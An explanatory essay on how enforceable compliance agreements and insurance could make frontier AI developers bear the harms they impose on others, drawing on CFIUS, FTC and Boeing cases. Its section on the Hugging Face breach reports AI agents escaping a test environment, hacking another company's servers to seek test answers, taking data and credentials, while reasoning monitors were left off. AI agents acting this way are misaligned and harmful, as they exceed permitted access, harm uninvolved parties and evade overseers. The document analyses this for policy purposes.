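# Enforceable compliance agreements and insurance as protection against the harms of advancing technology

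## Why the costs of advancing a technology fall on outsiders

Compliance agreements and insurance are two ways of protecting people from the harms of a technology that others develop. In a compliance agreement, a developer promises to take stated precautions, and another party can check and enforce that promise. In an insurance contract, one company takes on part of another's risk of loss in return for a regular payment. Most of the experience with such arrangements comes from nuclear power, oil drilling, foreign-investment control and vaccines. The newest case is artificial intelligence, in particular frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable AI models of their time.

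Compliance agreements and insurance address the same problem. A developer collects most of the income from a new technology, while much of the possible harm falls on third parties, people who did not make, sell or buy it. Economists call such a cost an externality because it lies outside the accounts of the firm that creates it. A manager who weighs the firm's costs against its income will leave it out, even without any ill will, and may approve a project that makes money for the firm but loses money for society as a whole.

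Outsiders also share in a technology's gains without paying for them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls for heavier liability but grants that advanced AI may bring medical breakthroughs and higher productivity. So harm to outsiders does not by itself prove that a company is moving too fast. The argument is stronger for precautions. A safety measure that costs less than the harm it averts is worth having whatever good the technology does, but the firm that would have to buy it gets only a fraction of the benefit.

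### Liability and insurance

The law's usual remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The victim ordinarily has to prove carelessness, but under strict liability the duty applies whether or not anyone was careless. In either case, a developer that expects to pay damages (the money a court awards) counts the harm among its own costs.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an ideal case in which everyone is rational and well informed, markets have no failures and courts work properly. A firm would then keep adding precautions until the next dollar spent on care prevented only a dollar of harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also lists reasons this may not happen in practice. Firms may lack the money to pay, competition may distort their choices, founders may be overconfident, and a company may expect the government to rescue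 it.

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if the disaster it causes is large enough. To illustrate the possible scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Insurance adds a second source of money to pay for losses. The insurer begins with underwriting, in which it assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, on what conditions and at what price (the premium). The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a clause that rules out a stated kind of loss. Liability insurance, the kind that matters most to third parties, pays the people the policyholder has harmed. It also creates moral hazard, meaning that a firm takes less care because someone else will bear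 the loss. Trout notes that the potential for moral hazard grows with the amount of cover.

### A $50 billion firm and a $1 trillion harm

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm, probability multiplied by size, is $10 billion a year. But the firm can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $0.5 billion a year.

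Suppose a precaution would remove the risk altogether. It would be worth $10 billion a year to society, but the firm, looking only at its own losses, would pay no more than $0.5 billion a year for it. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, the firm saves $1.5 billion a year by skipping it, and society ends up $8 billion a year worse off.

In general, if *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, *H* the harm and *W* the firm's worth, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*, while the firm's is at most *p* × *W* whenever *H* is larger than *W*. Once the harm exceeds the firm's worth, any further harm costs the firm nothing, so it loses no more from a $20 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. The share of the harm that the firm faces is *W* divided by *H*, here 5%, whatever the value of *p*. The 5% would therefore hold even if the 1% estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred,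 which matters because nobody has a reliable figure for *p* in frontier AI.

The $0.5 billion is also an upper limit, because it is the firm's expected loss if a court always finds the firm liable. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected loss would fall to $0.25 billion.

By the same arithmetic, the victims would share at most $50 billion, or five cents for each dollar of harm. They would probably receive less, since much of an AI company's value rests on future earnings that the disaster might wipe out. Friedman calls the firm's weak incentive to be careful underdeterrence and the victims' unpaid losses undercompensation. Fixing one may not fix the other. For example, a public fund that paid every victim in full would end undercompensation without giving the firm any new reason to be careful.

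A policy with a limit of $20 billion would change the sums a little. The premium would have to cover an expected payout of $0.2 billion a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. After the trillion-dollar disaster, victims could collect $70 billion instead of $50 billion. After a smaller accident with $15 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for all of it and the firm would pay nothing. Moral hazard is strongest in cases like this, unless the premium depends on the firm's conduct.

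### Why a cautious firm loses ground

Friedman argues that competition worsens the problem, because the first company to bring a very capable general-purpose model to market may win an outsized share of customers, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. A company that puts money and computing power into safety has less of both for getting to market first.

Friedman describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. A firm gains by pressing ahead if its rival is careful, and falls behind if it holds back while its rival presses ahead. Each therefore hurries, even if all would rather go slowly together. His example is Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". This remark is evidence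 of one executive's motive, but Friedman does not measure how much safety work the race displaces.

Once a company releases a tool for keeping AI systems under control, rivals can copy it, so the company that paid for the safety research keeps little of the advantage. Customers also put little pressure on companies to avoid harming strangers. A firm whose product injures its buyers loses sales on top of any penalty a court imposes, but bystanders were not buying the product, so they cannot respond by buying less. Trout therefore sees the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the product's users.

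Regulation could in principle close the gap by requiring the precaution. Friedman objects that developers know more than regulators, and that a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. This is part of the case for binding agreements and insurance, which can in theory adapt faster. But the people who draft the agreements and price the policies have the same lack of knowledge as regulators.

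### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task through a long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI ran them in an environment it believed was sealed, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

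According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials to its messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent took over an application that a customer was hosting on Modal, another cloud company. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. None of these actions improved the test score. OpenAI's customers lost no data, although the agents gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters.

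Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The victim also had to reconstruct the attack. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to analyse it, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 actions.

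OpenAI already had a precaution that it did not use on these tests, and this is the most revealing detail for the economic argument. It was running monitors that read its models' written reasoning on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This somewhat overstates how well the earlier monitors would have worked, since OpenAI had improved them with the hindsight of the incident before making the estimate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals on which the company failed to act, and OpenAI itself dates the first observation by an internal team to late May.

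It is harder to say whether the race for market share caused the omission. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for a safety purpose, to learn what the models could do at full strength and so what protections a released product would need. Jacobs notes that some security researchers attribute the breach to human error in setting up the test. Either way, the risk fell on a company that had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it.

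Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model chiefly responsible, isolated its tests more strictly and required monitoring of its more capable models during training and evaluation with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant cost and delay. Evidently a developer may accept such costs without a court order, but OpenAI did so after the harm had occurred, and its own systems were among those the agents had broken into.

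Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, has not sued OpenAI. Its head, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to building cyber defences and to release the full record of what its models had done. By the end of July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. When asked, Delangue said he did not want to sue. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him calling his company "a tiny startup with like 200 people" that lacked the legal resources or the will.

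On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI from breaking into computer systems, whether directly or through its agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions, which is the economists' argument made as a legal claim. The group relies in part on a California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. It seeks no damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), and Hugging Face is not a party. To show it has a right to sue, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

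California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming a culture that puts growth before safety and describing the breach as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is not the same as 80 confirmed attacks. In reply, OpenAI objected that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

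The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices. It also seeks the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, the return of money or property gained through it, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A court might count violations quite differently, and the orders and lost profits could cost far more. When the state filed its suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law.

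### Preventing harm, paying for it and revealing the risk

Protection against events like this can prevent the harm, pay for it, or reveal the risk to people who can act on it.

Preventing harm is mainly the job of compliance agreements. One could have required OpenAI to run its monitors on every test of dangerous abilities and given an outsider the right to check. Such a duty has an advantage over liability, because even a firm that can't pay full damages can switch on a monitor or admit an inspector. But if the only penalty for a breach is a fine, the agreement is again limited by what the firm can pay. The White House Accord, which AI executives signed on the day LASST sued and which Nautilus describes as voluntary, carries no penalty, so it is not a compliance agreement in the sense used here.

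Insurance prevents harm only indirectly, when an insurer charges careless firms more, inspects them or refuses to cover them. To reduce harm overall, these efforts have to outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Trout considers it settled that they sometimes do, but an open question how often and under what conditions. For the very worst outcomes, only prevention matters, because no policy can compensate the dead. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, though this is opinion rather than measurement.

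Insurance is mainly meant to pay for losses, while a compliance agreement does so only if its terms include compensation. But liability insurance would not automatically have helped Hugging Face, because it covers claims made against the developer, and a small company may decide that pursuing a claim is not worth the effort. Neither of the two lawsuits seeks damages for Hugging Face's clean-up.

Compliance agreements and insurance can both reveal risk. An agreement can require a developer to report incidents and open its records to auditors. An insurer asks questions before it sets a price, but it may keep the answers private. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI itself asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. They published 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*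 (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, weeks after its own staff had seen the first warning signs.

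## What makes a safety agreement enforceable

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the outside reviewers and the dates they would examine. An enforceable agreement would have given those choices to someone else. Such an agreement needs a precise duty, a way to check whether the developer is performing it, someone entitled to enforce it, and a remedy that leaves the developer worse off than if it had complied. Without a check, everyone else has to take the developer's word that it is complying. An inspector who finds a violation can only report it unless someone is entitled to enforce the agreement.

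US law already has a similar list. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. It can let a risky deal go ahead if the companies accept measures that reduce the risk. The measures must be likely to work, and the committee must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them.

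### Why "should" cannot be breached

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS negotiator examines the White House Accord, in which AI companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. The negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show such statements to be false. The better words are "will" and "shall".

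Two invented clauses make the difference plain. The first is in the style of a voluntary pledge:

> The Developer believes that it should monitor its AI agents appropriately during hazardous tests.

The second creates a duty:

> The Developer shall record every action its AI agents take during a Covered Test. It shall keep each record for twelve months and give it to the Inspector within 48 hours of a request.

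A developer that leaves its monitors off for a whole test has not broken the first clause, which states only a belief that the developer may still sincerely hold. "Should" makes the clause a recommendation, not a promise, and "appropriately" lets the developer judge its own conduct. Under the second clause, the developer must deliver the record of a particular test within 48 hours of the inspector's request, so a judge who knows nothing about AI could decide whether it complied.

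The word "shall" isn't enough by itself to make a promise enforceable, since "shall take appropriate care" would leave room for dispute over what care is appropriate. Some CFIUS agreements are deliberately vague in this way. JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, gives the example of measuring cybersecurity against "industry standard", which lets a company choose a recognised standard that suits its business. Broad wording also helps when a company grows or changes, because the company might otherwise keep to the letter of a narrow duty while defeating its purpose.

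That problem would be acute in AI, where a clause naming one monitoring program could be out of date within months. As a compromise, the agreement could specify what the developer must record, by when and for whom, and let the inspector update the technical standard. The definition of "Covered Test" would then need to prevent a developer from escaping the recording duty by calling a hazardous test something else.

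### How large the penalty has to be

Let *g* be what a firm gains from a breach, such as money saved or months gained on a rival. Let *q* be the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *W* the most the firm can pay. A firm that gets caught pays *F* if it can and *W* if it can't, which is to say the smaller of the two, written min(*F*, *W*). Its expected payment is that sum multiplied by *q*. A firm that cares only about money will comply if the expected payment is at least as large as the gain:

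*q* × min(*F*, *W*) ≥ *g*

If a firm would gain $3 billion from a breach that inspectors detect half the time, the penalty must be at least $6 billion for the average penalty to match the gain, and the firm must be able to pay it. A $3 billion penalty would cost the firm only $1.5 billion on average, leaving it $1.5 billion ahead.

Now suppose the firm can pay no more than $4 billion. Even a $100 billion fine would then fail, because the expected payment can't exceed $2 billion. Inspectors could fix this by catching 75% of breaches, since 0.75 × $4 billion is $3 billion. If they can't, the agreement needs a remedy besides a fine, such as a court order to stop a training run. Money that the firm posts in advance makes a fine easier to collect, but it raises the maximum payment only if it adds to what the firm could otherwise have paid.

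In practice, *q* has to include the chance that the agency in charge acts on what the inspectors find. If inspectors detect half of all breaches and the agency pursues half of those, *q* falls to 0.25 and the necessary penalty rises to $12 billion.

The formula leaves out several factors. Executives who fear prison or disgrace may comply even when the fine alone would not deter them, while overconfident founders may underestimate their chance of getting caught. A fine imposed six years later also deters less than one imposed next month. Nobody has good figures for frontier AI, and if a breach helped a developer reach the market first, *g* could be far more than $3 billion.

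### CFIUS mitigation agreements

CFIUS usually writes its conditions into a mitigation agreement or a national security agreement. *Investing In... 2026* (Ligelis, Fargo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a contract between the companies in a deal and one or more of the committee's agencies. It might forbid the American business to share certain technical knowledge with its foreign investor, or keep the investor out of systems that hold sensitive information. At the end of 2023, 246 such agreements were in force, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2025).

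Companies sign national security agreements and accept monitoring because they want their deals approved. *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* quotes John Demers, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, who said in 2020 that far fewer deals could clear review without effective monitoring.

The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, assigns at least one other agency with relevant expertise to each agreement. Officials visit sites, read regular reports and investigate suspected violations, and may bring in independent monitors and auditors. Many companies must also appoint a security officer, and some a security director. CFIUS expects these people to act in the interest of national security, to meet officials without other company representatives present, and to report any conflict between their duties. An AI developer could appoint a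 safety officer on the same terms.

Only the government can enforce a mitigation agreement. Besides fining a company, CFIUS can ask a court for an injunction, negotiate a plan to repair the damage or make the company submit future deals for review for up to five years. In some circumstances it can reopen its review of the original deal. CFIUS can then threaten a company with losing the approval it signed the agreement to get, however much or little cash the company has.

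CFIUS's largest fine so far was against the telephone company T-Mobile, which had signed an agreement in 2018 when it merged with a rival, Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, and in 2024 it settled the case for $60 million. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) quotes the company's milder account, that technical problems had affected a few requests for information by law enforcement agencies.

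With a 50% chance of detection, a $60 million fine deters only breaches worth up to $30 million. CFIUS has not said how much T-Mobile saved by its lapses, so we cannot tell whether the fine was large enough. The committee reports that T-Mobile has worked with it to improve compliance. That is encouraging, but the committee negotiated the settlement, and its statement does not include a count of incidents before and after.

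Two smaller cases from 2024 may be more useful as models. In one, the parties to an agreement failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary, which could have given the foreign buyer access to them. The buyer agreed to remove that danger by selling its stake in the subsidiary, and to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive once the sale and other repairs were complete. In the other case, a company's majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors, which left the post of security director empty and the board's security committee defunct. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million. An AI agreement would need a similar rule that makes removing the inspector a breach in itself.

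CFIUS sometimes responds to a violation with a letter recording it instead of a fine. It generally does this when a company's first violation was inadvertent and limited, and it considers whether the company reported itself. One such letter concerned a failure to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. This leniency lowers the expected penalty, but it may also raise the chance of detection by giving companies a reason to report their own violations.

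For most of its history, CFIUS rarely used its power to fine. Willkie (2024), a law firm, cites a Treasury statement that CFIUS issued three times as many penalties in 2023 and the first part of 2024 as in its previous history of nearly 50 years. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) revised the penalty rules to raise the maximum fines from 26 December 2024. Under the old rules, a party that had submitted forged documents and signatures paid $1.25 million, the most CFIUS could charge. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that a Treasury official spoke in late 2024 of nearly doubling the department's team.

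Larger fines and more staff don't guarantee enforcement. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2024 that the committee still had no documented process for deciding as a group when to enforce. Officials told GAO that this had made it harder to respond to certain violations. A committee of agencies brings more expertise to an agreement than a single agency, but its members have to agree before it can act.

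### FTC consent orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from deception. A company the FTC accuses can settle by accepting a consent order, a list of binding duties that may last for decades. Customers can complain to the FTC, but the agency decides whether to pursue a breach of the order.

Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. It forbade the company to mislead people about the privacy of their information and required it to keep a "reasonable" privacy program. The prohibition was fairly precise, but there was much room to dispute what counted as reasonable. According to the FTC (2019), within four months Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that apps used by their friends could obtain their information, although it was still sharing that information with the apps' developers. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would end the practice,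 but the commission alleges that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

The commission also accused Facebook of enforcing its rules against app developers inconsistently, often depending on whether it made money from the developer. If the accusation is true, Facebook profited from the breach, as the deterrence formula assumes.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty worldwide. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of that size would deter a breach worth up to $2.5 billion. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, most of it from advertising that relied on users' information, so the fine equalled about 33 days of revenue. The FTC did not estimate in its announcement how much the company gained over the five and a half years of alleged violations.

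Consumer Reports (2019), an American consumer organisation, welcomed the settlement but said it was not enough "to make a real difference" and called on Congress to give the FTC more authority and resources. The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two.

The new 20-year order fixed several weaknesses in the checks. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, must now gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The company must document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and send the record to the FTC within 30 days of discovering the incident. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies. A false certificate exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, which are harder to treat as a cost of business than a fine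 on the company.

If the FTC's allegations are right, the 2012 order did not stop the conduct it was meant to stop for at least about its first five years. Facebook settled, so the allegations never went to trial. The stricter terms of 2019 address the failures the commission had found, but they are not evidence that Facebook behaved better afterwards.

### Deferred prosecution agreements

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and agree to drop it later if the company meets the agreement's terms. A well-known recent example followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system. As a result, the FAA had relied on incomplete information and set a lower standard for pilot training.

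The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing took effect on 7 January 2021 for three years. It required the company to run a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations and to report on it regularly. Prosecutors decided that an independent monitor was unnecessary and relied on Boeing's own reports, partly because they thought the misconduct was not pervasive and senior management had not facilitated it.

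On paper, Boeing's agreement was easy to enforce. The Justice Department's fraud prosecutors could declare a breach in their "sole discretion", and Boeing had signed a statement of facts that it promised not to contest if the case went ahead.

Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of this was a fine. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion in compensation for the grounding of their aircraft, including payments Boeing had already made, and $500 million went to the families of the dead. The fine equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved because pilots did not need training in full-flight simulators. A fine equal to the gain does not deter a firm that thinks it might not get caught.

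Prosecutors also promised that if they revived the charge, they would recommend subtracting the $243.6 million Boeing had already paid from any new fine. The legal maximum was twice the gain, or $487.2 million, so if a court followed the recommendation, breaking the agreement could add at most another $243.6 million to the fine on the original charge. Boeing still had reason to fear a conviction, and prosecutors could charge it with any other federal crimes they knew of.

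In January 2024, the month the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice ended, a 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines had a mid-air emergency. On 14 May, the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. According to the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing had not sufficiently extended its anti-fraud program to manufacturing and quality control. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own safety assessments had warned that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives nevertheless prioritized moving aircraft through the factories over reducing such work. Boeing's anti-fraud department took no part in the assessments.

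Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, in part because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of monitor. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Under the new agreement of May 2025, Boeing paid a second $243.6 million, bringing its total fine to the legal maximum, and another $444.5 million for the families. It also promised to spend at least $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programs, counting from July 2024. In return, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charge.

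Under the agreement, Boeing would choose a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge O'Connor wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He called the prosecutors' worry about losing at trial "unserious", given Boeing's confession. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, since a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

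Boeing's conduct changed in some respects. It had appointed its first global head of compliance in May 2020, before the agreement, and the department credits it with "considerable steps" during the three years, including new rules and training on honesty towards regulators. These changes seem to have focused on the original offence and not to have reached the factory floor in time. The department also reports meaningful improvement since the breach, but the FAA had increased its own oversight in January 2024, so it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them tied to the Alaska Airlines emergency. Boeing had also allegedly interfered with the independence of safety officials.

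Boeing's case shows the risk of relying on a single enforcer. The duty was binding, the department found a breach, and Boeing had the money to pay, but the consequences depended on prosecutors whose position changed with the administration. A developer that expects a friendlier government in a few years will assign a lower value to *q*, regardless of the terms of its agreement.

### Why outsiders usually cannot sue

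The families of the dead had the most reason to enforce Boeing's promises. In 2022 O'Connor ruled that they were legally crime victims, and in 2023 he found that the department had violated their right to be consulted before it signed the first agreement. But he also held that he had no power to review or change the agreement's terms. When the families appealed, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that their appeal was premature.

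The families tried again after the charge was dismissed. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. They also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was right. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complains that the same court first called their challenge premature and then too late. The court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

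The families wanted to undo the agreements, not collect on them, but the court's reasoning also suggests why collecting would be difficult. The court treated a promise not to prosecute as a kind of contract and held that private citizens generally have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. Under ordinary contract law, usually only the parties can enforce a contract, even if other people benefit from it. The same obstacle applies to CFIUS agreements, whose parties are companies and government agencies.

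One reason to keep outsiders out of a settlement is that they may disagree with one another. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families actively supported the 2025 deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Another reason is that a company might hesitate to settle with the government if any outsider could later reopen the settlement.

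Outsiders can still sue for harm they suffered. In both agreements, Boeing promised not to use a family's share of the compensation fund to block that family's other claims. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the second crash. Such suits can bring in more money than a share of a fund, but they come after the harm and don't give anyone the right to demand an inspection beforehand.

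A third-party-beneficiary clause would change this by naming outsiders who may enforce a contract they did not sign. Added to the duty to record AI agents' actions, it might read:

> If the Developer's agents enter any person's computer system without permission, that person may enforce this duty in court and recover losses caused by its breach.

Under a clause requiring OpenAI to keep the records and hand them over, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had failed to do so and that the failure had caused a loss, such as the cost of reconstructing the attack. It would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. It might struggle to recover its other losses, because keeping records does not by itself stop an intrusion. A duty to run monitors and halt a test when they raise an alarm would cover more of the harm.

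The clause would also make enforcement less dependent on one agency. In the earlier example of a $3 billion breach, inspectors detect half of all breaches and the agency pursues half of those. If outsiders sued successfully over half of the detected breaches that the agency did not pursue, *q* would rise from 0.25 to 0.375. The necessary payment would fall from $12 billion to $8 billion, provided that private claims cost the developer as much as the official penalty. Claims for small losses would cost less, so the clause might need to set a minimum sum for each breach.

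Developers would probably resist a clause that lets outsiders sue, or accept it only in exchange for vaguer duties. One way to reassure them is to give the agency 60 days to act before an outsider may sue. The clause would also have to be public, because people can't enforce an agreement they don't know exists. CFIUS, for example, seldom names the companies it fines. Victims would still need money for a lawyer, so the clause would do more for one as small as Hugging Face if the developer also had to pay the legal costs of anyone who proved a breach.

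## The agreements that bind frontier AI developers in 2026

Frontier developers have made many promises about safety, and they can withdraw most of them without anyone's permission. A company's own safety policy binds it least. A company that breaks a joint pledge such as the White House Accord also faces some public embarrassment. A company can be taken to court for breaking an undertaking to a public official or breaching a statute. Several recent statutes, though not agreements themselves, make a company's own safety policy enforceable.

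### Company safety policies

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three describe dangerous abilities a future model might have, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company means to have ready by the time a model has them. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one.

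Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is again the prisoner's dilemma, since a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when stopping is expensive, and that is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. Anthropic broke no agreement by rewriting the policy, because nobody else was a party to it.

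### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control for each company:

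1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
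4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The list is sensible. In July 2026, OpenAI had suitable monitors but was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A team doing the second job should have noticed this.

The Accord binds its signers to very little. Connor Martin, the former CFIUS negotiator who objected to the words "believe" and "should", also points out in his criticism for the Council on Foreign Relations that the signers' one "will" comes near the end, where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. National Law Review notes that the Accord has no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no requirement to publish what they find. The Accord also doesn't say what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.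 A company could hire a friendly evaluator, keep the report private and still claim to have followed the Accord. An outsider couldn't verify or enforce any of it, so the Accord would fail the CFIUS test.

Martin also objects that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. A company has a business reason to move staff and computing power to safety only if safety work would earn as much as making its models more capable. He cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company with losses that large badly needs its next model to sell.

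An earlier voluntary scheme had a similar weakness. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a licence or advance clearance.

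### Could the FTC enforce a voluntary promise?

The Accord may still have some legal force. Its signers declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Unlike a statement about what companies should do, this is a claim about the signers that could be false. The FTC treats a statement, including a voluntary promise, as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a signer told customers it had outside auditors but never hired any, the FTC would have a case.

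Deception law would offer only limited protection. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can only seek an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it was already under a 2012 order. A signer could also hire a weak auditor without deceiving anyone, as long as it described the arrangement accurately. And deception law protects customers, but the people who most need protection from a frontier model may never have bought anything from its developer.

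CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* appeared on 30 September, the day after the Accord. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer and concerns potential violations of consumer protection law. The FTC wants documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, which depends on what a company told its customers.

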